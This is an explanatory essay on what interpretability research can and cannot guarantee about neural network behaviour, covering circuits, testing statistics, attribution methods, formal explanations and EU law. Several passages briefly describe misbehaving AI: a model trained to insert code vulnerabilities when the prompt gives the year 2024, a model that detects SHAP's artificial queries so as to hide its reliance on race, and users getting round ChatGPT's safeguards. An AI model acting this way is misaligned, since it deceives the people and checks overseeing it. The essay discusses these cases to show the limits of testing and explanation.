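# What interpretability research can and cannot guarantee about neural network behaviour

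## What a guarantee about a neural network would have to say

Interpretability research tries to explain why neural networks produce the outputs they do. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and most systems that recognise images or speech. Some interpretability researchers study which parts of an input mattered to a single output. Others look inside the network and try to recover the computation it performs. In the 1980s, researchers were already studying what small networks had learned, and the subject grew rapidly with the language models of the 2020s.

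Much of the recent work is motivated by safety. A company that wants to release a model, or an official deciding whether to allow it, would like a guarantee about the model's behaviour, for example that it will not deceive its users or insert security holes into the code it writes. Knowing how the model works seems like a natural way to support such a guarantee. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, observes that many researchers assume this link and few have tested it.

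A guarantee is a statement about behaviour that holds for every input in a stated set, or with a stated probability, under stated assumptions. It needs a specification, which describes exactly the inputs and the required behaviour. Without one there is nothing to prove. An example is "For any request of up to 500 words, the answer contains no number from this list of customers' bank cards", which somebody could in principle prove or refute. "The model is honest" doesn't qualify because it doesn't say which inputs it covers or exactly what behaviour counts as honest.

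### How a trained network works

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its smallest unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on, often replacing a negative sum with zero. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 4 computes 2×3 − 1×4 = 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −2, which it replaces with 0. Once training ends, the weights stay the same for every input. The outputs, here 2 and 0, are called activations, and the network computes them again for each input.

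Training sets the billions or even trillions of weights in a large language model. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes, developers start with random values and have the model predict the next word in snippets from an enormous amount of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and this repeats trillions of times. Developers therefore write the training procedure but not the rules the model ends up following. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms either. Anyone who holds the model can read every weight and record every activation, which is far more than a neuroscientist can get from a brain, but a list of a trillion numbers does not let anyone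 predict what the model will do with a new prompt.

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in the version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer makes two additions to them. An attention step brings in information from other tokens. Then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a block of ordinary neurons, works on each token's list separately. Writing *h* for the lists as they enter a layer:

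*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, a running total kept as a list of numbers. The final list is therefore the starting list plus the outputs of all the components, so a researcher can ask how much any one component contributed. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for each possible next token. Software then usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer a thousand times and then a harmful one.

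### Features, circuits and experiments on them

One prompt can illustrate most of the field's vocabulary. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model had computed "Texas" as an intermediate step or had just memorised a similar sentence.

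A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that stands for something a person can name. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas that were active on this prompt, even though the prompt doesn't contain the word.

Features rarely line up with single neurons. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so that one neuron takes part in many features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but when each feature was rare, it stored all five as partly overlapping directions in a plane. The overlap causes some interference, but it does little harm because rare features seldom appear together.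 Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis in the case of large language models. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common in these models, but they can have other causes.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. For example, the Dallas circuit runs from the Dallas features to the Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin operates alongside it.

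Researchers test a circuit by interfering with it. Ablation means removing a component's activation to see how the output changes. Lindsey and colleagues went further than removal and pushed the Dallas features below zero, and the model named the capitals of other states. Patching means replacing an activation with another value, often one recorded on a different prompt. The researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, identified the California features, and activated them while suppressing the Texas ones. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step was real and that the answer depended on it.

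Explainability methods, by contrast, score the parts of an input by their influence on one output, usually without describing the computation in between. For the same prompt, they would probably give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital" and leave out Texas, which appears only in the model's internal computation. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the intermediate steps from the weights and activations. Sharkey and colleagues describe this as the difference between explaining why a model made a particular decision and explaining how it solves a general class of problems. The second explanation matters more for a guarantee, which mostly covers cases that nobody has examined yet.

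### Four strengths of assurance

A person deciding whether to rely on a network can hope for one of four kinds of assurance. From strongest to weakest, with invented examples:

| Assurance | What a claim might look like | What it rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof for every input in a stated set | However a user swaps the words of this request for synonyms, the output stays within these limits. | A specification and a sound calculation |
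| Statistical bound over a stated distribution | On requests like last month's, the model fails at most 3 times in 10,000, with 95% confidence. | Random samples that resemble real use |
| Detector with measured error rates | The monitor catches 95% of sabotaged code and wrongly flags 1% of sound code. | Labelled examples that resemble real cases |
| Expert judgement from partial evidence | After a month of varied investigation, we think sabotage is unlikely. | The evidence gathered and the experts' skill |

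A proof can rule out failures, which even a very determined search cannot do. Ladner and Althoff make this point about attacks, which are deliberate attempts to find an input that misleads the network. A successful attack finds one bad input but cannot rule out a worse one. A certified bound covers every input in a specified set, including those nobody tried, but nothing outside that set. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict their surroundings, similarly notes that a formal guarantee applies only under its assumptions about the environment and its disturbances.

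Those assumptions can be demanding. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists three requirements for a safety guarantee: a specification, a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), and a verifier that produces a certificate others can check. The promise about bank cards doesn't need a world model, because it concerns only text. A promise that a system never harms anyone does need one, because whether a sentence does harm depends on who reads it and what that person does next. The paper also accepts a reliable upper limit on the probability that the system breaks its specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise includes systems that meet their specification with a guaranteed probability.

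A detector limits how many failures go undetected, not how often the model fails. If a model sabotages 1 answer in 10,000 and the monitor catches 95% of these, 1 answer in 200,000 gets through, provided the monitor works as well on real sabotage as it did on the labelled examples. Expert judgement gives no figure that an outsider could check, but it can draw on every kind of evidence, and it addresses the broad question that a proof often has to leave out. A rough statistical bound over real traffic may well be more useful for a release decision than a flawless proof about swapping synonyms in one sentence.

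### Why an explanation is not yet a guarantee

The Dallas finding is that there is a circuit in this network that produces this behaviour on these inputs. This is an existence claim, so a single well-tested case is enough to establish it. A safety promise is a universal claim that the output is acceptable for every input in the set, whichever circuits are active. A single counterexample refutes it, and favourable cases do not establish it unless they cover the whole set or come with an argument that does.

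Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs". They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they "cannot guarantee it". Their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even on those it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Elhage and colleagues considered getting from the existence claim to the universal one by listing all of a model's features, which would allow statements that begin "no feature in this model…". In a network without superposition, researchers can make the list by going through the neurons one by one. With superposition, the features outnumber the neurons and nobody knows in advance where they lie, so nobody can tell when the list is complete. Even a complete list would not settle the matter. A model that can follow the plot of a spy novel has to represent deception somehow,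 so the presence of a deception feature proves very little. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the useful claim would be that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits.

In practice the search is always partial. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports "we found no deception circuit" after examining 30% of a model's computation. The circuit may be in the other 70%. They recommend that such a team report which components it searched and claim nothing about the rest. Switching off a bad mechanism does not guarantee that its function is gone either. Quanta Magazine describes cases of "emergent self-repair", in which researchers deactivated part of a model and other components took over its function.

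A guarantee also does not require an explanation. A network that takes 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a computer can run them all. This gives a perfect guarantee without showing why it holds. Language models have too many possible inputs for this approach. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts that are only ten tokens long. Any guarantee about a language model therefore has to cover inputs that nobody will ever run, either through formal verification, which bounds the output over whole sets of inputs at once, or through statistics.

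### What testing alone gives

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 requests at random, runs the model once on each, and sees no failure. Let *p* be the true failure rate. One run passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

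*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (2010) gives this derivation of the rule of three. The rule is well known in medicine, where *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise assume that a run of operations without complications proves a technique is safe.

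For 10,000 clean runs, the bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. The expected number of failures is the rate times the number of uses (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026), so the bound allows 300,000 expected failures over a billion uses. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot establish that. The tester would need 3 billion clean runs to lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses. Typical evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

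More refined statistics do not help much. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method that gives both a lower and an upper limit. With no failures in 10,000 runs, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is about 3.7 in 10,000. Seeing no failures also makes it hard to compare models. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 runs per model typically turned up no failure, so the researchers could not tell whether extra training on secure examples had made failures rarer. They needed a much larger and more expensive round of sampling to confirm that the training had helped.

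This arithmetic depends heavily on the assumption that the samples resemble real use. One problem is that an average over many requests can hide one that produces harmful outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some queries harmful outputs appear only after 10,000 or more samples of the same query, so a tester who runs each query once will nearly always miss them.

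Conditions also change after the test. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. By the rule of three, this record gives a 95% upper bound of three failures per million miles. One might conclude that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles, but a car that fails exactly that often would still have a 37% chance of a clean record. Even the bound of three may no longer hold if human drivers later learn to drive more aggressively around such cars. Users of a chatbot can be actively hostile. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, and people found ways around its safety measures within a day of release.

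The worst case is a model that behaves differently when someone tests it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Even ten million clean runs with 2023 prompts would put no limit on the failure rate with 2024 prompts.

Knowledge of a system's internals could in principle provide evidence that more testing cannot. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components, where the system fails only if both do. If each fails at most once in *n* uses and the failures are independent, the system fails at most once in *n*² uses. Two safeguards that had each passed 10,000 clean trials would then let through at most 90 failures in a billion uses, compared with 300,000 for one safeguard alone, though with somewhat less than 95% confidence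 because both bounds have to hold. Testing can bound each safeguard's failure rate, but it cannot readily show that the failures are independent, because joint failures would be far too rare to observe. Somebody would have to establish independence from an account of how the two safeguards work.

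## Explaining a single decision

Most explainability methods score the inputs to one decision, such as a refused loan or the label on a photograph. Researchers call this feature attribution, where "feature" means an input such as income or a pixel, not a pattern in the activations. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists applications in clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis. People who read the scores often want to know what the model would have decided if an input had been different. A reliable answer would be a small guarantee about how the model behaves on inputs close to the original.

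### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A saliency map shows the gradient at every pixel of an image, so bright areas mark the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Gradients are cheap to compute and exact for tiny changes, but they can miss the cause of a decision. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

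*F*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

where ReLU is the operation that replaces a negative number with zero. The output climbs from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, although *x* is the only input and is entirely responsible for the output.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline *x*′ that stands for the absence of any input, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

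IG_*i* = (*x_i* − *x*′_*i*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x_i* dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is their product, 1. In general, the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. This is useful when the output is an amount to be divided among the inputs, such as an insurance premium. The method needs 20 to 300 gradient computations per decision.

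The baseline affects the result. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black always scores zero because *x_i* − *x*′_*i* is zero, however heavily the network relies on it. Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with identical outputs on every input receive identical scores. This requirement is sensible for dividing up credit, but it means the scores cannot distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same outputs.

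### LIME and a fault it found

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs no access to the inside of a model. To explain how a model classified a piece of text, LIME deletes random sets of words and runs the model on each shortened version. It then fits a simple linear model *g*, which adds up one weight for each word present and uses only a limited number of words. It looks for weights that make this sum small:

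Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

The sum runs over the shortened texts *z*. The real model's output is *f*(*z*), and π(*z*) is larger for texts that resemble the original, so *g* has to match the model best on those texts. The weights in *g* are the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. Explaining one prediction of Inception, a Google image classifier, took about ten minutes.

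Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a support vector machine, an older kind of model than a neural network, that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of posts held back from training, but LIME showed that it was relying on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-back posts came from the same collection, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem. When the researchers removed the headers, the classifier relied instead on the names of people who posted often.

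Attribution is best at explaining a single decision. One explained prediction was enough to raise the suspicion, and a word count confirmed it. An explanation that showed nothing wrong would have been much weaker evidence, because LIME describes the model only near one text and only in terms of the pieces it can remove. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of image patches can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. LIME's linear approximation, *g*, can also fit badly if the model is strongly nonlinear near the input, but LIME can at least measure and report how well *g* matches the model on the sampled texts.

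### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the theory of how to share a joint cost or gain among several participants. Start with every input at its baseline value, switch the inputs to their real values one at a time, and note how much the output changes at each switch. The order matters, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. For input *i* out of *n*:

φ_*i* = Σ_*S* [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

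The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have their real values and the rest have baseline values. The factor in front is the share of input orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the popular SHAP method on this idea and proved that only one attribution in a certain class has a set of desirable properties. Computing it exactly is rarely possible. The pixels in a small 100 by 100 image can be ordered in 10,000! ways, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. The general-purpose version of SHAP therefore approximates the attribution, assuming that the inputs are independent and the model is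 linear.

Uniqueness also depends on the properties one requires. For the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with a baseline of zero and inputs *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to *x*₁, the smaller input, while Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss this example, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

A more serious problem is that two models can share an explanation. Suppose two lenders score applicants from 0 to 1. Let *x*₁ be 1 for an applicant with a steady job and *x*₂ be 1 for an applicant with a clean credit record, with 0 as the baseline for both. The first lender multiplies the inputs and the second averages them, so an applicant who has both scores 1 with each lender.

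| | *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ | *g* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each input | ½ | ½ |
| Integrated gradient of each input | ½ | ½ |
| Plain gradient for each input | 1 | ½ |
| Score if *x*₁ falls to 0 | 0 | ½ |

With *f*, the first switch changes nothing and the second adds 1. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½. With *g*, every switch adds ½, so the Shapley values are also ½. An applicant who sees only these values cannot tell whether losing the job would cost the whole score or half of it. The plain gradient differs between the two lenders here and correctly predicts how far each score would fall, because each function is a straight line in *x*₁ once *x*₂ is fixed at 1.

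### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation addresses the applicant's question directly. It is an input *x*′, as close as possible to the real input *x*, for which the model gives a different decision:

minimise distance(*x*, *x*′) subject to decision(*x*′) ≠ decision(*x*)

For a refused applicant, the result might be "with €3,000 more income, the answer would have been yes". This is useful for anyone who wants to change or contest a decision, and it is easy to check by running the model on *x*′. If the model approves *x*′, the claim is exactly true of that model. But it covers only that one input, so €5,000 more might not work, and the same change might not help a different applicant. There are usually many counterfactuals, and the choice of distance determines which one the applicant sees. A poor choice may produce advice that nobody can act on, such as being ten years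 younger.

### Testing whether saliency maps depend on the model

An edge detector can trace the outline of a bird without using a trained model, so a saliency map that traces the same outline can look like a good explanation of the label "bird" even if it shows nothing about the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) therefore tested whether popular maps depended on the model they were supposed to explain.

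"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The first replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. The second trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should look quite different from those of a properly trained one. The networks ranged from Inception to small classifiers of handwritten digits and items of clothing.

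Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to highlight whole regions. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced much the same map however many layers the researchers randomised. A doctor or engineer using that map would have seen a property of the image rather than what the network had learned. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising just the top layers removed almost all correlation between the new ranking of the scores and the original. But the maps remained similar when the scores' signs were ignored, and the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised.

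*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the data. When the researchers built images containing several objects and trained the model to attend to only one of them, guided backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did. The original photographs often had just one prominent object, so a trained network and a random one could reasonably produce similar maps.

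Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, found that the maps changed greatly when the weights were randomized, and concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because a map computed from the weights by an arbitrary formula would also change with them. On suitable data, the test can show that a method is useless for debugging the model, but a method that passes may still be wrong.

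### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that the problem with the two lenders is general. Their theorem covers every complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

For a model *F* with a single input, a baseline of 0 and a real input of 1, completeness forces the score to equal *F*(1) − *F*(0). One model's output might rise steadily from 0 to 1. Another's might rise to 2 at the halfway point, then fall back to 1 and still be falling as it passes the real input. Both models give the input a score of 1. If the input is income, earning more helps the applicant under the first model and hurts under the second.

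The proof does the same for models with many inputs. It fixes any behaviour one likes near the real input, then bends the function further away until the attribution takes any chosen value. This needs two assumptions:

- There is an interval around the input's value in which to study the model, and the baseline puts some weight outside it. If the baseline is the training data, one training example outside the interval is enough.
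- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain the bent functions. Their pieces are flat or straight, and ReLU networks of moderate size can represent them.

Now suppose a user has to decide from the scores whether the output rises or falls with income. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of recognising a falling model, and specificity the guaranteed chance of recognising a rising one. The theorem states that

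specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the model and answers "falling" 90% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1. No rule based on the scores can guarantee a better trade-off.

These are worst-case figures, and attribution methods might work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 test examples from each dataset, they moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the network's output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment, both at finding the direction that would raise the output and at finding inputs that mattered. Plain gradients and LIME often did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image result may overstate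 the problem, since the test treated each pixel as a separate input and people usually read a saliency map by region. The tabular result is harder to dismiss because one of the five datasets covered credit approval, a decision for which people want such advice.

The theorem does not apply in some cases. Most attribution methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. The plain gradient is reliable when the change to the input is small enough, but SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even then because they still depend on the distant baseline. The most useful way around the theorem is to run the model on many altered inputs instead of using attribution.

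That last approach comes with a guarantee if there is a known limit *L* on how fast the output can change. Suppose the question is whether moving one input by up to δ can shift the output by ε or more. If any altered input changes the output by a detectable amount, the model certainly depends on that input, so there are no false alarms. After *n* random trials the chance of catching a real dependence is

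1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))^*n*

With *L* = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, five trials give about 92%. For ten inputs that may act together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that reaching over 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials, and the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The method works for a narrow question about a few inputs, once someone has stated the question precisely and justified the value of *L*.

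Another response is to score groups of inputs instead of single inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when a group of inputs is correlated, scoring inputs one by one fails even for very simple functions, and that scoring groups can succeed. In the lending example, the first lender's score could be assigned to the pair of inputs and the second lender's to each input separately, which would distinguish the two lenders.

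All of this assumes nobody is trying to mislead the user. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model based its decisions on a sensitive attribute such as race, while SHAP attributed them to a harmless one such as age. SHAP can be fooled this way because it queries the model on artificial mixtures of real and baseline values. A model that can detect those mixtures can behave differently on them, much as the code-writing model in Barez and colleagues' example did depending on the year in its prompt.

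### Explanations with a proof

Formal explanations replace the score with a statement that a computer can prove. A formal explanation is a set of inputs that, held at their present values, guarantee the same decision whatever values the other inputs take. An algorithm can find one by starting with every input fixed and freeing them one at a time. After each step, a solver, a program that searches for a counterexample or proves that none exists, checks whether the decision can now change. If it can, the algorithm fixes that input again; otherwise the input stays free. The inputs still fixed at the end form an explanation from which none can be dropped.

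Suppose both lenders approve any applicant with a score of at least ½. For the first lender, freeing either input allows a refusal, so the explanation must contain both. For the second, a clean credit record alone is enough, since the score is at least ½ with or without a job. A steady job alone is also enough, so the explanation depends on which input the procedure frees first. The lenders' formal explanations differ even though their Shapley values were identical. The second lender's explanation also guarantees that every applicant with a clean record gets the loan.

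Explanations of this kind take a lot of computation. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels needs 784 calls to the solver, one per pixel, and each call can be very slow. Every ReLU neuron is either on or off, so 1,000 neurons have about 10^301 possible patterns. Good solvers skip most of these, but no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) used networks with one hidden layer of at most 20 neurons. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2023) handled small classifiers of digits and traffic signs, partly by limiting how much the value of each free pixel could change. Language models with billions of weights are many orders of magnitude larger than these networks.

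Besides size, the type of input limits how many cases a proven explanation covers. For a table with a dozen columns, "everyone with these three values gets the same decision" may cover thousands of real people. An explanation for a photograph may instead fix hundreds of pixels at exact values, and the next photograph will share almost none of them. The proof is still valid, but it covers very few of the images the network will see.

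### What the law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have some automated decisions explained. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The company must give any information it considers a trade secret to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

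The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual. A company that answered with a list of SHAP scores would risk being wrong, for the reasons Bilodeau and colleagues set out. Running the model again with the changed data would show whether the result changes.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the system is used for one of the high-risk purposes in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

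The right in Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, according to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027, so the right probably has little practical force before then. Systems already on the market by that date stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

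Both rights concern a decision an organisation has already made about one person. A lender that refuses someone a loan can fully satisfy both rights by explaining that refusal accurately, without showing anything about how its model will treat the next applicant.

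## Recovering the full algorithm of a small network

To know how a network will treat the next applicant, one would need the rule it follows on every input. Researchers have come closest to finding such a rule in small networks trained on a single mathematical task. They have also traced one narrow skill through a real language model, though less completely.

### Modular addition

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, so 10 + 5 = 3 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It received two numbers and gave a score to each of the 113 possible answers. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon memorised these but kept failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through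 the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out the algorithm from the weights and activations. The network places each number at an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. For a number *a* it computes cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which rise and fall in waves as *a* increases. Here *w* = 2π*k*/*P*, where *P* is the modulus and the whole number *k* is the frequency of the wave. The middle of the network combines the waves for *a* and *b* using two identities from school trigonometry:

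cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

The last step scores every candidate answer *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. With a prime modulus such as 113, this happens only when *c* is the right answer.

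Take modulus 5, with *a* = 3 and *b* = 4. The sum is 7, which leaves a remainder of 2. At frequency 1, each step is 72°, so 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. Together they make 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, and 144° is where 2 sits. The scores are:

| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score at frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
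| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The answer 2 scores highest at either frequency alone, but adding the two scores widens its lead over the next-best answer from 0.69 to 2.5. The extra frequencies matter much more for modulus 113, where the best wrong answer at any single frequency would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network used five frequencies, whose waves all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

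The researchers checked this account in several ways. The weights leading from the neurons to the output matched ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, with an error under 0.55%. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a single frequency, and replacing them with the corresponding formulas left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made performance much worse, while removing everything except those five cut the loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70%. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores.

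Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier stages of training and measured how well the network could do with only the five frequencies. The circuit had been forming between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, but performance on unseen sums stayed flat during that time, so test results gave no sign of it. Performance jumped later, when the pressure in training towards small weights removed the memorised answers. Because the measurement required knowing the final algorithm, it could not have served as an early warning the first time.

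### Different algorithms for the same task

An explanation of one network need not carry over to another, even if both learned the same sums. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. They called the algorithm above the Clock. It has to multiply a value from *a* by a value from *b*, which an attention step can do. When the researchers fixed the attention so that it always weighted both numbers equally, the network appeared to use another method. It averaged the two points on the circle and read the answer from the direction of the midpoint. This gives the score

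|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

They named this the Pizza, because the midpoints for each answer fall in a pair of slices inside the circle. The extra factor is small when *a* and *b* are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. With modulus 5 and frequency 1, the right answer scores 0.81 for 3 + 4 but only 0.31 for 0 + 2.

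Both networks got every sum right, so Zhong and colleagues could not distinguish them by their answers and compared the sizes of their scores instead. When they isolated one circle in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for 75%. That circle alone gave 33% accuracy, while three circles with different frequencies gave 91%, because each compensated for weaknesses in the others. Many other networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, met the researchers' strict test for arranging the numbers in circles.

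Later work disputes how different the two algorithms are. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one general method, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates that lie close together on its circle, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined hundreds of trained networks. One was a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and its first layer of neurons contained the same disc of midpoints as a Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. If they are right, the standard account of the field's best-known example had a middle step wrong, even though its formula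 for the output fitted well.

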